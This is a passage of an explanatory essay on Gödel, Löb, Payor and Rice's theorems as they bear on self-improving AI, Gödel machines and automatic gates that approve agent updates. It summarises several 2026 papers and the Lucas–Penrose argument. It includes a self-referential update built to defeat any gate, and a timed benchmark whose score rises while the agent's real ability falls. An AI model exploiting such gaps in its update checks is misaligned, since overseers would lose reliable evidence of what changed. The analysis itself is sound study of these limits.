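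The same researcher has lost interest in approaching tiling through Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious constructions. He would rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties than require a proof for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, and hopes to replace the theorem there with Payor's lemma:

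If T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof is much shorter than Löb's:

1. T proves φ → (□φ → φ), because a conditional holds whenever its conclusion does.
2. By C1 and C2, T proves □φ → □(□φ → φ).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □φ → φ.
4. By C1, T proves □(□φ → φ), and by the assumption it proves φ.

This proof uses neither C3 nor a self-referential sentence.

Critics also noted that experts in AI and program verification had mostly ignored the Löbian obstacle. A computer scientist from outside the field suggested waiting at least a decade or two before judging the work by its influence. More than a decade has passed, and the programs named after Gödel machines use tests or a fixed statistical procedure instead of proofs. This suggests that the obstacle is not an urgent engineering problem. But these programs keep their standards of evidence fixed, so we can infer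 less from them about machines that replace their own.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about Gödel's theorem and AI comes from treating three different claims as one.

| Claim | Does it follow from the second theorem? |
|---|---|
| A consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own soundness | Yes, because proving soundness would also prove consistency |
| No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one is an improvement on the other | No, it follows from Rice's theorem |
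| Human mathematicians can do something that no machine can | No, it needs further assumptions about people |

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Scores higher than the current agent" is such a property if the score depends only on behaviour.

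The second theorem applies to one formal system at a time, and a stronger system can often prove what that system cannot. For example, ZFC proves that PA is sound. Rice's theorem applies to every decision program, whatever axioms it uses, but it concerns infinite sets of questions and never makes a single question undecidable. A program that prints "yes" correctly answers the single question "Is PA consistent?" without proving anything.

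### No gate recognises every improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects proposed updates. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and nothing else.

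Suppose such a gate exists, and let the current agent be a program that outputs 0. A proposed update q can run the gate on itself and do the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

1. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
2. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q exists. The theorem lets programs refer to their own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets sentences refer to themselves. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that programs can achieve at least two different scores.

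Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They go further and show that a search procedure can also fail when it only has to find one improvement on a list of proposals, if there is one, and may read the code that generates the list. In their example, the first entry is a program like q, which is an improvement only if the search does not choose it, and all the other entries are copies of the current agent.

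Randomness does not help either. If a gate used coin tosses and gave the right verdict on every pair with a probability of at least two thirds, another program could decide every pair correctly by working through all possible tosses and taking the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists.

The result is less restrictive than it sounds. If the gate rejects q, then q behaves like a one-line program that outputs 1, and the theorem does not prevent the gate from accepting that program. The gate must miss some program, but it can still accept another that performs equally well. The rigged list does not include such an alternative, but designers can use a different source of proposals.

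### Improving without a proof of improvement

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof, so if its proof system is sound, every rewrite it accepts is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that, with the simple score they use, any sound proof system used this way misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every update that has a proof, but no program can list every real improvement, because that would require confirming that the old agents never output 1, however long they run.

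The second theorem gives an explicit example. Suppose the current agent searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the new agent outputs 1 immediately. The new agent scores 1, and the old one scores 0 exactly if T is consistent. So the new agent is an improvement exactly if T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove that the new agent is an improvement.

But T can prove that the new agent is at least as good, since no program scores higher than 1. A gate that requires only this will approve the switch, and if T is consistent, the machine improves, although it cannot prove that it has. Whether a rewrite helps depends on what the two programs do, not on what anyone can prove about them. Evolution produced human brains from much simpler ones without any proofs. The second theorem restricts which improvements a machine can justify in a given system, so it prevents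 them only if the machine requires that justification.

### Gates with a time limit

Moser and colleagues also describe a case in which a reliable gate exists. Suppose the gate tests at most 100 candidates, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each for at most a million steps. It scores a program 1 only if the program outputs 1 within those steps. The gate can then run the current agent and all the candidates, and return the first candidate that scores higher than the agent. It always finishes, returns only improvements by this measure, and finds one if the 100 candidates include one and the generator produces them all in time.

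The self-referential candidate no longer works. To react to the gate's verdict, it would have to run the gate, which would have to run the candidate. It could not finish within its million steps, so it scores 0.

A gate like this reliably measures only the limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far that score can diverge from real performance. An agent might solve all of 20 tasks, but too slowly for a timed benchmark, so it scores 0. Each update could then make it fast on one more task but unable to solve another. The gate accepts every update because the score rises. After ten updates, the agent solves ten tasks quickly and fails the other ten, so its score has risen from 0 to 10 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

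This failure happened because the gate measured the wrong thing, not because of Gödel's theorem. The programs are simple and always finish, so even a modest system of arithmetic can prove that each update makes the agent worse. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In this example, that would reveal the loss once the limit is long enough for the slow answers.

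Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes. But the theorems would apply if a program that always finishes could reproduce that person's verdicts. People may well judge real proposals better than a test suite does, but that alone would not exempt them from this limit.

### Stronger conclusions from the same theorems

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that self-improvement schemes are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying its own general intelligence. He defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources. He then applies Rice's theorem to show that no program can correctly decide which agents qualify.

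The proof probably does not work as it stands. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. A certifier could run such an agent until its budget runs out. Moser and colleagues show that even an agent's average reward in an uncertain environment can be calculated exactly if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, a program can calculate the probabilities and rewards as fractions, and the agent's computing per step is limited. Certification might still be impossible with infinitely many tasks, but showing that would require a different argument.

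Even if the theorem held, it would rule out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent. A self-improving machine needs to judge only the successors it considers, and it can reject any it cannot assess.

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, argues that the gains from expanding an AI system must eventually shrink towards zero. This follows from simple arithmetic, because he measures ability by the share of a fixed range of tasks that a system can solve and assumes that a larger system never loses an ability. The share cannot exceed 100%, so at most ten expansions can each add 10 percentage points or more. The result does not limit how quickly the expansions follow one another, and it does not cover new kinds of task.

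That proof doesn't use the logical theorems in the title, as Majumdar points out. He uses them separately to argue that some logical questions remain unsolved at every stage. Each system's formal theory leaves some sentences undecided, and he infers that the whole system cannot solve them. That doesn't follow, because a system might reach the right answer by some method other than a proof in that theory. Deciding those sentences might also be a negligible share of the tasks anyone cares about.

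In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a threshold that a system would have to cross to keep improving itself without outside help. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. For language models, they suggest that the threshold is introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and choose changes on that basis. They use Kleene's theorem to construct programs with this ability.

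They believe current language models have not crossed the threshold, and describe this as an assessment of the models' architecture, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Part of their evidence is that models that revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse without outside feedback. The second theorem does not explain these failures. A Gödel machine has a complete description of its own code and still cannot prove its axioms consistent, so crossing the proposed threshold would not remove the Löbian obstacle.

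### Are human mathematicians exempt?

The sceptics' observation that people get by without proving themselves sound may bring to mind a much more ambitious argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in books published in 1989 and 1994. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly what some consistent system T can prove.
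2. By Gödel's first theorem, T does not prove its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that T cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Step 3 is the weak point. Gödel's argument shows that G is true if T is consistent, and T proves this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that T is consistent. Hilary Putnam already made this objection in 1960. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent, but a program that uses ZFC can prove it. A system that captured everything a person could ever prove would presumably be so complicated that the person might not recognise it as a description of his own reasoning, let alone be able to tell that it is consistent.

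People are also sometimes wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902. Gödel concluded more cautiously in his 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about whole numbers that people can never settle. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

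The comparison with people therefore gives no reason to think machines are inferior. Mathematicians rely on PA without having proved it consistent in PA, and a machine can do the same if its designers give it Con(PA) as an axiom or let it act on evidence short of proof. The machine would then risk relying on an inconsistent system, as Frege did.
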